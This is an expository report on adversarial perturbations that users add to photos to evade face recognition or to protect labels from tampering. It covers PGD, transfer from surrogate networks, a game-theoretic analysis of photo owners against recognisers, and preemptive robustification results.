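# Preemptive adversarial perturbations that protect images from recognition systems: the first-mover argument and its limits

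## How face recognition works and how a small image change defeats it

A protective perturbation is a small change that someone makes to a photograph's pixels before sharing it, to control what a recognition system will later output for it. The usual purpose is privacy. For example, a person might slightly alter a holiday picture before posting it, so that her friends see nothing odd but face recognition software fails to connect the picture with her name. A less familiar use is to prepare a photo so that an image classifier still labels it correctly after a third party has tampered with it.

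Interest in the subject grew after 2020, when the New York Times reported that a private company, Clearview AI, had collected more than three billion photos from public sources and used them to build a face recognition system. *SoK*, a 2021 survey of "anti-facial recognition" tools by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, counted more than a dozen new proposals within twelve months. Judging these tools requires knowing how a recognition system processes a photo and why a change too small to notice can change the result.

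### From a photograph to a name

Suppose a shop camera photographs a woman called Ana, and the shop wants to identify her. A face detector first draws a box around her face. The software then locates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotates, scales and shifts the picture to align them with a standard template, and crops away the rest. These steps make up the front end, and deployed systems generally work this way, according to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026). The recognition network therefore never receives the pixels of the original file, which is a problem for anyone who alters them. In the paper's experiments, the front end shrank a region about 199 pixels wide from a 256-pixel photo to 112 pixels, which blends neighbouring pixels together.

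The aligned crop goes into a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, the embedding. In the widely used method that Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in *ArcFace* (2018), the crop measures 112 by 112 pixels and the embedding has 512 numbers. The network is trained to sort photos by person, and one of their datasets has 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. The training objective adds a penalty to the angle between each photo's embedding and the centre of the right person's cluster. The network can only offset this penalty by placing each person's embeddings close together and well away from everyone else's. After training, engineers discard the sorting layer and keep the embedding, which also works for people who weren't in the training photos. Because the method gives every embedding the same length, only direction matters, and the natural measure of similarity is the cosine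 of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The system now compares Ana's embedding with those of a gallery, the stored photos of people whose names the operator already knows. The new photo is called the probe. Gallery photos often come from social media or from passport and driving-licence files. The photos that trained the network are a separate set, usually of other people, and many operators license a network instead of training one. The sets can overlap over time. Wenger and colleagues mention, for example, that US border authorities add photos taken at entry points to a larger reference database.

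There are two common ways to turn similarities into an answer. One is to declare a match whenever the cosine exceeds a fixed threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable false-accept rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares to be the same person. To set this rate at 1%, Parlayıcı and colleagues formed all 124,750 possible pairs from 500 ordinary face photos and placed the threshold at the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceeded. On aligned crops, this gave 0.179 for the network IR152 and 0.467 for the network FaceNet. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be a match on IR152 but clearly not on FaceNet, so a similarity score means little unless one knows the network and its calibration.

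A system can also fail to match two photos of the same person. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes the rate of these failures, the "false non-match rate", as one of the two key metrics in the tests run by NIST, the US standards institute. A user who hides from a recogniser is in effect trying to raise that rate for herself alone.

A false-accept rate of 1% is far too high for a large search. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested algorithms on 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. At that rate, comparing a probe with one photo of each person would return about 123,000 wrong names. Large searches therefore either use a much stricter threshold or drop the threshold and rank the gallery by similarity. NIST (2021) calls the ranked mode "investigation" and reserves "identification" for searches with a threshold above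 zero.

Ranking is the nearest-neighbour approach, usually scored by rank-k accuracy. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) counts a search as successful at rank k if the right person appears among the k gallery photos closest to the probe. Rank-1 accuracy measures how often the closest photo shows the right person. A rank-50 search is harder to evade and probably more realistic, since police often work from a list of suspects. If Ana drops from first place to seventh, she evades a rank-1 search but gains very little, because she is still in the top 50. To evade a rank-50 search, she needs at least fifty photos of other people to be closer to the probe than any photo of her.

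### Many tiny changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that uses only multiplication and addition.

The simplest possible recogniser multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and sums the results. A positive total means "this is Ana" and a negative total means "this is someone else". A 112 by 112 crop in three colours has 37,632 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and Ana's photo scores +5. Her perturbation budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314) per value, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

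Lowering a single value with a positive weight by 0.0314 takes about 0.0003 off the score, which is nothing. But Ana can do this everywhere, lowering the values with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, and then every change pulls the same way:

37,632 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 11.8

Her score falls from +5 to −6.8. No single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because roughly half the pixel changes would raise the score and half would lower it. In this example the typical net effect is about 0.06, some two hundred times smaller than that of the aligned change. An aligned change shifts the score by the budget per pixel times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so the shift grows with the image even though the budget per pixel stays fixed.

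A real network has no single list of weights, so the gradient takes their place. It measures how the network's output would respond to a tiny increase in each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, a one-step technique called the fast gradient sign method. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by shifting each value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

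The linear explanation is not quite right for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from a photo to its adversarial version and found markedly non-linear behaviour even close to the original photo. The adversarial directions were less linear than random ones. The arithmetic above still shows how tiny changes can produce a large effect, but a gradient computed at the original photo can become inaccurate a short distance away, so it makes sense to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

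This is what projected gradient descent, or PGD, does. (When the aim is to increase a quantity, the same procedure is gradient ascent, and the name has stuck regardless.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. For a face, the steps are roughly these:

1. Start from the original photo plus a little random noise within the budget. The noise matters here, because at the unaltered photo the distance between old and new embedding is zero and its gradient is zero too, which leaves no direction to move in.
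2. Run the altered photo through the network and measure how far its embedding now lies from the original one.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a small fixed step, say 2/255, in the direction that increases the distance.
5. Project back onto the budget. If a value started at 120 and the budget is 8, anything above 128 returns to 128 and anything below 112 returns to 112.
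6. Repeat from step 2, often for several dozen rounds.

In symbols, x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the quantity to increase, α is the step size and Π is the projection. Some studies limit the total distance between the two images instead of the change per pixel, and the projection then shrinks the whole perturbation to fit that limit.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. Each time, the loss climbed steadily, levelled off after a few steps and ended at nearly the same value. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. They tested this on two datasets of very small images, handwritten digits and the ten-category CIFAR-10, so applying the claim to face photos is an extrapolation. PGD and its variants are still the usual choice.

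### Working on a stand-in network

Step 3 requires computing gradients through the network, which Ana cannot do with a commercial face search service. She may not even know that a given service exists. She can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a face recognition network that she can run herself, and hope that it also works on the service's network. Researchers say that a perturbation transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to compute it. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that when a user has only surrogates, the claim of protection depends entirely on transfer.

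Perturbations transfer because networks trained for the same task tend to respond to similar features. The toy recogniser shows that how well they transfer depends on how similar the networks are. Suppose the shop's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's at 60% of the pixel values. The changes there lower Ana's score and the changes at the other 40% raise it, so the net drop is a fifth of 11.8, or about 2.4. That is far more than random noise would cause, but she still scores +2.6 and the shop still recognises her. At 75% agreement, the drop is 5.9 and the shop no longer recognises her.

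Measurements on real networks show the same kind of loss. Cherepanova and colleagues computed perturbations on one 152-layer face network and cut its rank-50 accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%. The same perturbations left rank-50 accuracy at 49.6% on a second 152-layer network with a different internal design. The user may never learn which case applies to her, since whoever runs the recogniser has no reason to show her its results.

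Zhang and colleagues are encouraged that a decade of new network designs has not eliminated adversarial examples. This seems true, but the fact that every new network has some perturbation that fools it does not guarantee that the perturbation already in Ana's photo will work.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The same mathematics serves users who want quite different things, and results for one aim often say little about another.

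Ana may want to alter a photo that somebody will try to identify, such as a picture she posts under a pseudonym and worries a stranger will run through a face search. The altered photo is then the probe, the gallery holds ordinary photos of her, and the perturbation has to move the probe's embedding away from the embeddings of those photos. Researchers distinguish dodging, where the system fails to match her to herself, from impersonation, where it matches her to a chosen other person. Successful impersonation does not guarantee dodging, because an altered face can pass the match threshold for both the other person and Ana.

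She may instead want to alter the photos that a system trains on or stores in its gallery, so that it later fails to recognise her in an ordinary street-camera picture. Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) targets systems that train on her photos, while LowKey targets the gallery. In both cases, she controls neither the probe nor the photos of her that friends and employers post. Under nearest-neighbour matching, a single unaltered photo in the gallery may be enough to identify her.

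The remaining aim is to keep a photo correctly classified, not to hide it. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider a tamperer who intercepts a photo on its way to a website and perturbs it so that the site's automatic tagging gets it wrong, perhaps insultingly. To guard against this, the user alters the photo before sending it. In the toy example, she would use her budget to raise her score from +5 to +16.8, and a tamperer with the same budget could only bring it back down to +5. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) classes this as a "pre-attack" defence, as opposed to training a more robust model or cleaning up images after an attack. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, also use a surrogate, so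 they can compute the protection without any access to the classifier that will process the photo.

Even among privacy tools, a "protection rate" can refer to different experiments. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, alter a user's stored photos and report how often nearest-neighbour search then misidentifies the user's unaltered photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly report how often an altered photo's similarity to its own original falls below the match threshold, and they also count a photo as protected if the detector finds no face in it. The two rates are therefore not comparable.

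Papers on this subject use "attacker" and "defender" inconsistently. Wenger et al. and Shan et al. call the privacy-seeking user the attacker, since she is technically attacking a model. Radiya-Dixit et al. do the same and call the company that trains the model the defender, though they note the oddity of a defender who invades the user's privacy. Moon et al. call the party who alters the photo the defender, and Zhang et al. use "protector" and "adversary". In this report, the user owns the photo and alters it before release, the recogniser tries to identify who or what is in it, and the tamperer alters it after release to cause a wrong label.

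### The case for acting first

Most research on adversarial examples involves two parties, one who perturbs inputs and one who runs a model, and leaves out the image's owner. The first-mover argument starts from the observation, which Moon and colleagues state directly, that users hold their images before any adversary does. Until she releases a photo, the user has the only copy. She can make slightly different versions that would look the same to her friends, release the one that suits her best, and delete the original, so that a recogniser or tamperer has to work from the version she chose. If a recogniser fails on some of those versions, or if the changes a tamperer can make are too small to alter their label, then holding the photo first gives her an advantage that she can use without anyone's cooperation.

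Once someone else has copied a photo, the person who perturbed it can no longer change the perturbation in that copy, whatever the operators of the recognition system do next. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues press this objection hardest.

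## The 2017 game between a photo owner and a recogniser

That objection is about the order of moves, and game theory has exact tools for such questions. Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, appear to have been the first to apply them to near-invisible perturbations, with a photo's owner and a recogniser as the players. Shokri (2014), in *Privacy Games*, had already used game theory to work out how people should distort their location before reporting it to an online service, and Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, had done something similar for filters that hide faces and other identifying data. Neither studied adversarial perturbations.

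### One move each

Ana chooses how to perturb a photo, and the recogniser chooses how to process it before it reaches the network. Each side knows all of the other's options but not which one the other has picked. The recogniser's payoff is the percentage of photos it identifies correctly, and Ana's is the percentage it gets wrong. The two payoffs always add up to 100, so this is a constant-sum game.

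Oh and colleagues used 4,820 head shots of 366 people from Flickr albums to estimate the game's payoffs. The recogniser tunes the last layer of its network on about ten ordinary labelled photos of each person, then has to name the person in the altered photo (the probe). Random guessing among the 366 names would be right 0.3% of the time. GoogleNet, the main network in the study, identified 87.8% of the unaltered photos.

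Ana's perturbation budget caps the distance between the original and perturbed photos at 1,000, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, this allows a change of about 2.6 levels per value. The paper describes the budget as 2% of the pixels changing by a single level, but that would give a distance well below 100. Ordinary noise, blur or a grey bar across the eyes gives almost no protection at this size, since GoogleNet still recognised at least 84% of the photos.

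The recogniser has six options. It can leave the photo alone, shift it by up to 10% of its width or height, add random noise, blur it, crop it and enlarge the crop to the old size, or combine all four treatments. Whenever it processes a photo, it averages the network's scores over five versions. These treatments take little computation and need no retraining. In an earlier test on handwritten digits, they raised recognition of perturbed images from 0% to between 58% and 76%.

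### Going past the boundary

DeepFool, a method for computing perturbations, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. At each step, it estimates which wrong name has the nearest decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the answer switches from one name to another. It then changes the image just enough to reach that boundary and stops as soon as the answer changes. DeepFool cut GoogleNet's recognition rate to 0%.

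Oh and colleagues then resized the perturbed image from the network's input size to the original photo's size and rounded the pixel values to whole numbers so that an image file could store them. Any user has to do the same before posting. Even without any countermeasure by the recogniser, recognition rose to 51.8%.

There seem to be two reasons. First, DeepFool would leave Ana's score in the toy recogniser at something like −0.01, so an accidental change of +0.02 would identify her again. Second, DeepFool's perturbations were tiny. Their total distance was at most about 100, or roughly a quarter of a level per value, and rounding to whole levels can remove much of a change that small.

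The paper's own method, GAMAN, keeps going. The name stands for "gradient ascent, maximal among non-ground-truth" and is also a Zen Buddhist term for endurance. At every step, the method finds the wrong name that currently has the highest score and increases the gap

L = (score of that wrong name) − (score of the true name).

The wrong name can change from one step to the next. The step size is fixed, and the method continues for up to 100 steps even if the recogniser's answer has already changed, so the photo ends up well past the point where the recogniser first gets it wrong. After resizing and rounding, GoogleNet recognised only 4.0% of these photos.

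GAMAN alone protected photos less well once the recogniser processed them. Recognition rose to 15.0% with noise, 16.7% with cropping and 22.2% with blur. DeepFool gave little protection against blur, with recognition at 72.5% compared with 81.2% for unaltered photos. The paper's remedy is "vaccination", which computes the perturbation on processed copies of the photo. To vaccinate against blur, Ana's software makes five randomly blurred copies of the current image and runs each through the network. It traces each gradient back through the blur to the unblurred pixels, averages the five gradients and takes one step. It repeats this at each step with new random copies. The processing must be differentiable so that a gradient can pass through it, and blurring, shifting, cropping and adding noise all are.

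Vaccination against blur cut recognition of blurred photos from 22.2% to 5.8%. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), which protects photos that a recogniser trains on, applies the same idea to cropping and resizing. It builds both into its optimisation because the perturbation has to survive steps that the user will never see.

### Solving the game by hand

Each number below is the percentage of photos that GoogleNet identified. Ana picks a row to keep the percentage low, and the recogniser picks a column to keep it high.

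| Ana's perturbation | No treatment | Shift | Noise | Blur | Crop | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAN alone | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Vaccinated against shift | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Vaccinated against noise | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| Vaccinated against blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Vaccinated against crop | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
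| Vaccinated against all four | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The blur vaccine has the best results in most columns of the table. The combined vaccine is weaker against blur because it divides the same number of gradient computations among all the treatments. The noise vaccine doesn't help against blur. Oh and colleagues suspect this is because noise adds fine detail to an image while the other treatments smooth it.

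If the recogniser can see which row Ana has chosen, it will pick the largest number in that row, so she should choose the row whose largest number is smallest. That row is the blur vaccine. The recogniser's best response is to add noise, and it then identifies 8.6% of the photos.

If the recogniser has to commit first and Ana can see its choice, she picks the smallest number in the column it chose. The recogniser's best column is then blur, where the smallest number is 5.8. With the same photos, network and options, the rate is 8.6% when Ana moves first and 5.8% when she moves second. Hamm and Mehra (2017) note in *Machine vs Machine* that in any such game, seeing the other side's choice before making one's own can help and never hurts.

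When neither side can see the other's choice, both do better by randomising. Only two rows and two columns matter here. Let p be the probability that Ana uses the blur vaccine, with the combined vaccine otherwise. If the recogniser adds noise, it identifies 8.6p + 5.2(1 − p) percent of the photos, and if it blurs them, 5.8p + 9.5(1 − p) percent. As p rises, the first figure goes up and the second goes down, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

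8.6p + 5.2(1 − p) = 5.8p + 9.5(1 − p)

p = 4.3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.61

Both figures are then 7.3%. The same calculation for the recogniser, with q as the probability of adding noise, gives q = 3.7 / 7.1 ≈ 0.52 and again 7.3%. Neither player would do better with the options left out. The recogniser would identify at most 3.1% of the photos if it used any of the other four treatments against Ana's mix, and at least 13.7% if Ana used any of the other four perturbations against its mix.

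It is no accident that both calculations end at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every constant-sum game with finitely many options has a value v that each side can secure by randomising in the right way, whatever the other side does. This is the minimax theorem. For larger tables, a computer finds the best mix by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. If θᵢ is the probability of row i and pᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, the problem is:

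minimise v, subject to Σᵢ θᵢpᵢⱼ ≤ v for every column j, with every θᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ θᵢ = 1.

The guaranteed limits for other networks were 4.9% for VGG, 6.4% for AlexNet and 8.5% for ResNet. AlexNet is an exception because Ana should use the blur vaccine every time. The recogniser's best response is to blur the photos, and her best response to blurring is still the blur vaccine, so the order of moves makes no difference.

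A recogniser that plays badly does worse than 7.3%. For example, if it gave each of its six options an equal chance, Ana could hold it to 3.4% with the blur vaccine.

### When the photo gives the choice away

The 7.3% guarantee holds only if the recogniser doesn't know which vaccine a photo contains. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes between revealing the probability of each move and revealing the chosen move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player loses nothing by announcing that she will play each move a third of the time, but she loses a lot if her opponent sees her move in time to respond. Likewise, Ana's software could publish its 61/39 split without weakening the guarantee, as long as nobody can tell which vaccine a given photo received.

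But Ana releases the photo, and the recogniser can study it for as long as it likes before choosing a treatment. The following analysis is based on the payoff table and is not a result from the paper. If the recogniser could always tell the two vaccines apart, it would add noise to photos with the blur vaccine and blur those with the combined vaccine. It would then identify 0.61 × 8.6 + 0.39 × 9.5 ≈ 9.0% of the photos, so randomising would leave Ana worse off than using the blur vaccine every time, when it would identify 8.6%.

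The recogniser could remove most of the benefit without telling the vaccines apart perfectly. If it guessed the vaccine correctly 85% of the time, it would identify 8.4% of the photos under the 61/39 mix. Ana's best remaining mix, about 90/10, would only lower that to 8.2%.

Related tests suggest that it may be possible to identify a vaccine from a photo, but this is still an open question. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a network to identify which of 17 combinations of method and budget had produced a perturbation. It was right 99.4% of the time when given the perturbation itself, which a recogniser couldn't calculate without the original photo. From the altered images alone, accuracy was about 55%. The researchers then estimated each perturbation by compressing the altered image as a JPEG and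 subtracting the result from the altered image, which raised accuracy to 85%. Smaller perturbations were harder to classify, and the 17 classes included quite different methods, whereas Ana's two options are variants of one method. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) reports that altered images also contain information about the network used to compute the perturbation, such as its type of architecture.

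The recogniser may not need to guess. It can add noise to one copy of the photo, blur another and keep both names. The table allows it only one answer, but an investigator can work from a shortlist. Against the blur vaccine, the two names would include the right one for between 8.6% and 14.4% of the photos, depending on how often both treatments succeed on the same photo.

### What the 7.3% leaves out

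The payoffs understate Ana's protection because they count only altered photos, and the recogniser's treatments also damage ordinary ones. Adding noise raises recognition of photos altered with the blur vaccine by 8.2 points, but lowers recognition of unaltered photos by 23.8 points, from 87.8% to 64.0%. If the recogniser had to treat every photo alike, adding noise would improve its overall results only if at least about three quarters of the photos were altered. A company that searches millions of ordinary pictures would probably not do it. But the damage to ordinary photos wouldn't deter a stalker who has a single photo of someone and suspects that she has protected it.

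Most of the other assumptions make the protection look better than it is. The game assumes that Ana knows every treatment the recogniser might use. Oh and colleagues show that if she doesn't know about the noise treatment, her best choice appears to be the blur vaccine every time, with a guarantee that the recogniser will identify at most 5.8%. But the recogniser adds noise and identifies 8.6%. The increase is small because the blur vaccine also works fairly well against noise. The table also contains a much worse case. If noise were the only treatment Ana knew of, she would use the noise vaccine and again expect at most 5.8%, but a recogniser that blurred the photos would identify 23.6%.

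Ana also knows which network the recogniser uses and has its weights. She computes each perturbation on that network, so the 7.3% includes no loss from transferring the perturbation to a different one. Oh and colleagues concede that this setup may be unrealistic. In another experiment, they built perturbations to fool one network while helping another. GoogleNet's recognition rate fell to 8.7%, while AlexNet's rose to 97.9%, from 83.8% on unaltered photos. They did this on purpose, so it isn't a typical case of failed transfer, but it shows that a photo that fools the network Ana tested can be unusually easy for another network to identify.

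The network in the game is also fixed, and the recogniser can only process photos before they reach it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the ability to retrain gives whoever runs the model a significant advantage if the party perturbing the inputs has to go first. A perturbation method that doesn't depend on the recogniser's final model will produce images with some stable statistical pattern, so the recogniser can collect examples and train a new model that handles them better.

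In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, Hamm and Mehra used a one-step perturbation to raise a network's error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%. When they retrained the network on perturbed digits, its error rate on them fell to 1.5%. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, and the error rate rose to 89.2%. At each stage, the side that had moved last was far ahead. Ana can apply a new perturbation only to photos she hasn't released yet, so a contest over many rounds is much harder for her than the single round in the table.

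Ana's guarantee is harder to determine if the recogniser can retrain, because its options then include every possible setting of the network's weights. Oh and colleagues left that game unsolved. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) later proved that a broad class of games with infinitely many options still has a value, provided that both sides can randomise. They also showed that a perturbing party who has to choose without seeing the classifier can and should randomise. But the value of a game can be very bad for one of the players. If Ana's options stay the same, giving the recogniser more options may raise the 7.3% but can't lower it.

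Economists call a game with a fixed order of moves a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Hamm and Mehra point out that in privacy problems, the party that alters the data usually leads and the classifier follows. Shokri likewise gives the adversary the advantage, because the adversary draws conclusions after seeing the distorted data. Shokri advises assuming the best possible inference from the start and choosing the distortion that protects best against it. Choosing the row with the smallest maximum, which gave 8.6%, follows this advice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the loss from a visible choice by comparing the payoff when one side leads with the payoff when both choose at once. In the GoogleNet table, Ana's loss is 8.6 − 7.3 = 1.3 percentage points.

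*Two-Party Privacy Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2016) models the reverse order, in which an organisation that computes statistics from people's data first announces how much privacy protection it will add, and people then decide whether to distort what they submit. The organisation has a reason to commit publicly because it wants accurate data, but a face search company has no such reason. Ana can still move second against a system that is already running if she can test her photos on it before posting them, but she moves first against any system built or updated afterwards.

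## Strengthening a photo before an attacker can tamper with it

Committing first put Ana at a slight disadvantage in the 2017 game, because the recogniser could choose how to process her photo after seeing it. She is in a better position when the classifier's operator wants the same label she does. Suppose she uploads a photo of her dog to a site that labels pictures automatically, and an attacker intercepts it on the way. She and the site's operator both want the label "dog", so the operator has no reason to undo her changes to the photo.

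Moon and colleagues designed preemptive robustification for this situation, which may be rarer than they suggest. Most sites now encrypt uploads, which should stop an outsider from altering a photo in transit. But the method would work the same way against someone who downloads Ana's photo, perturbs it and posts it again.

They consider two kinds of tamperer, both with full access to the classifier. A grey-box tamperer doesn't know that Ana has altered the photo and treats it like any other picture. A white-box tamperer knows that she has altered it and which algorithm and settings she used.

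### An example in one dimension

Imagine a photo is a single number, and the site labels positive numbers "dog" and negative ones "cat". Ana's original is at 0.3. She and the tamperer can each move it by up to 0.5.

If Ana uploads the original, the tamperer moves it to −0.2 and the site labels it "cat". If she first moves it to 0.8, uploads that version and deletes the original, the tamperer can only get it down to 0.3, and the site still labels it "dog".

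The safe places make up what Moon and colleagues call the robust region. For a tamperer with budget ε, the ε-robust region of a classifier c contains every image whose label survives all changes of size ε or less:

R_ε(c) = {x : c(x′) = c(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

In this example, the robust region consists of the numbers above 0.5 and those below −0.5. A photo is preemptively robust against a grey-box tamperer if some image within Ana's budget δ of it has the right label and lies in the robust region. Her photo at 0.3 passes this test when δ is 0.5, but fails when δ is 0.1 because she could only reach 0.4.

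A white-box tamperer knows that Ana's software moves photos by 0.5, so they can work out that the photo now at 0.8 started at 0.3. With a budget of 0.5 measured from 0.3, they can move it to −0.2, where the site labels it "cat" again. This changes the intercepted photo by 1.0, twice the grey-box tamperer's budget.

Ana has only chosen the tamperer's starting point. The boundary is where it was and the tamperer is as strong as before, so her choice helps her for as long as the tamperer measures from that point. Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether an attacker gets to pick the starting image or has to accept a random one, but here Ana, the defender, picks it.

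### Finding a safe point

The idea of perturbing an image to help a classifier was about a year old. An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image to raise the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure to lower the loss. Salman and colleagues designed stickers and surface textures for objects whose owner also runs the vision system, such as a landing pad for drones. On photos with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, a sticker covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. They also tested their textures in simulated snow and fog, but a tamperer, unlike weather, searches for the most damaging change.

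Lowering the loss at the photo itself may do little to stop an attacker, since a network can be very confident about one image and wrong about a slightly different one. When Wang and colleagues adapted Salman and colleagues' method to perturb whole photos within a small budget, accuracy under attack was 74.0%, the same as without protection. Moon and colleagues' algorithm raised it to 82.2% in the same test.

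Their algorithm lowers the loss at the worst image the tamperer could reach. If x₀ is the original, x_r the version Ana releases and x_a the tampered version, the problem is:

minimise over x_r the maximum over x_a of ℓ(x_a, y),

subject to ‖x_r − x₀‖ ≤ δ and ‖x_a − x_r‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the label that the classifier gives the original, and ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to y. Because one optimisation problem sits inside another, this is called a bi-level problem. Ana's software approximates the solution as follows:

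1. Run the classifier on the original and note its label. Start from the original or from a random point within Ana's budget.
2. Play the tamperer. Add a little noise to the current version and run 20 steps of PGD to raise the loss, staying within ε of the current version.
3. Work out how the loss at this attacked copy would change if the current version moved, and move the current version in the direction that lowers it.
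4. If the result is more than δ from the original, project it back onto the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2, 100 times in all.

In the one-dimensional example, the first inner attack moves 0.3 to −0.2, where the loss is high. The loss there falls as the number rises, so the outer step moves Ana's version up, perhaps to 0.4. The next attack lowers it only to −0.1. The two steps repeat until her version reaches 0.8, where the projection stops it.

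Step 3 could take a lot of computation, because the attacked copy depends on the current version through 20 attack steps. With a per-pixel budget, the second derivatives drop out of the calculation, because each attack step uses only the sign of the gradient and a tiny change to the photo almost never flips a sign. With a limit on total distance, each step instead divides the gradient by its length, which shrinks towards zero as the photo becomes safer, and the exact calculation can then produce extremely large values. Moon and colleagues leave out the unstable terms. In the case they plot, this approximation strengthened the photo and the exact gradient didn't.

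If the loss at the worst reachable image is below about 0.69, the classifier still gives the label more than half of its probability, so it still predicts that label. The algorithm got 99.3% of correctly classified test images below this level. The worst case was presumably estimated with PGD, since nobody can compute the true one for a large network.

Wang and colleagues needed about 34 seconds to strengthen one 32-pixel image on a data-centre processor, but later methods are much faster.

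Ana's photos don't come with labels, so the software uses the classifier's own label. If the site misclassifies her dog as a cat, the software will protect the label "cat". Accuracy under attack can therefore hardly rise above the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photos.

### Training the classifier to match

The site can help by training its classifier with such photos in mind. In ordinary adversarial training, engineers perturb each training photo to raise the loss, then teach the network the right label for the perturbed copy. This pushes the decision boundary away from the originals but usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered photos.

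Moon and colleagues add a step before the attack in training, moving each photo in the direction that lowers the loss. They then attack the moved photo and train on the result. Running their full algorithm on every training photo would take too long, so the added step is a single gradient step without an inner attack. It uses the true label, which is available during training.

In the one-dimensional example, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training must output "dog" from −0.2 to 0.8, the range a tamperer can reach from 0.3. With the new scheme, it must do so only from 0.3 to 1.3, because the training procedure has already moved the photo to 0.8. The original can stay close to the boundary, so there is more freedom to place the boundary where it suits ordinary photos. A likely drawback is that unstrengthened photos are easier to tamper with.

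### Results

Moon and colleagues tested 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. They gave Ana and the tamperer equal budgets. Their main attack was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks, including two versions of PGD, and counts a photo as lost if any of them succeeds, because a single attack can fail badly on a network that another breaks easily.

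The table gives the percentage of photos with the correct label after AutoAttack. "Standard" means a classifier with ordinary adversarial training, and "matched" means one trained with the new scheme. The total distances of 0.5 and 3.0 are measured with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. Either distance, spread evenly over a photo, allows each value to change by about two levels out of 255.

| Images and budget | Unaltered, standard | Grey-box, standard | Grey-box, matched | White-box, standard | White-box, matched |
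|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 51.68 | 81.70 | 82.88 | 86.72 | 88.54 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 27.52 | 47.14 | 48.24 | 56.24 | 61.01 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 71.21 | 83.56 | 89.32 | 79.48 | 80.79 |
| ImageNet, total distance 3.0 | 27.58 | 43.32 | 43.60 | 37.49 | 47.54 |

Against a grey-box attacker who could change each pixel only by a limited amount, strengthening the photos raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet looks low partly because the standard classifier labeled only 56.24% of the photos correctly even without tampering. Among the photos it labeled correctly without tampering, strengthening raised the share that kept the right label under attack from 49% to about 84%. On CIFAR-10, that share rose from 60% to 94%.

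The matched classifier added little more than a point in these two tests, apparently because it was more accurate in general. Its accuracy without any attack was 1.8 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points higher on ImageNet. With a limit on total distance, it added almost six points on CIFAR-10.

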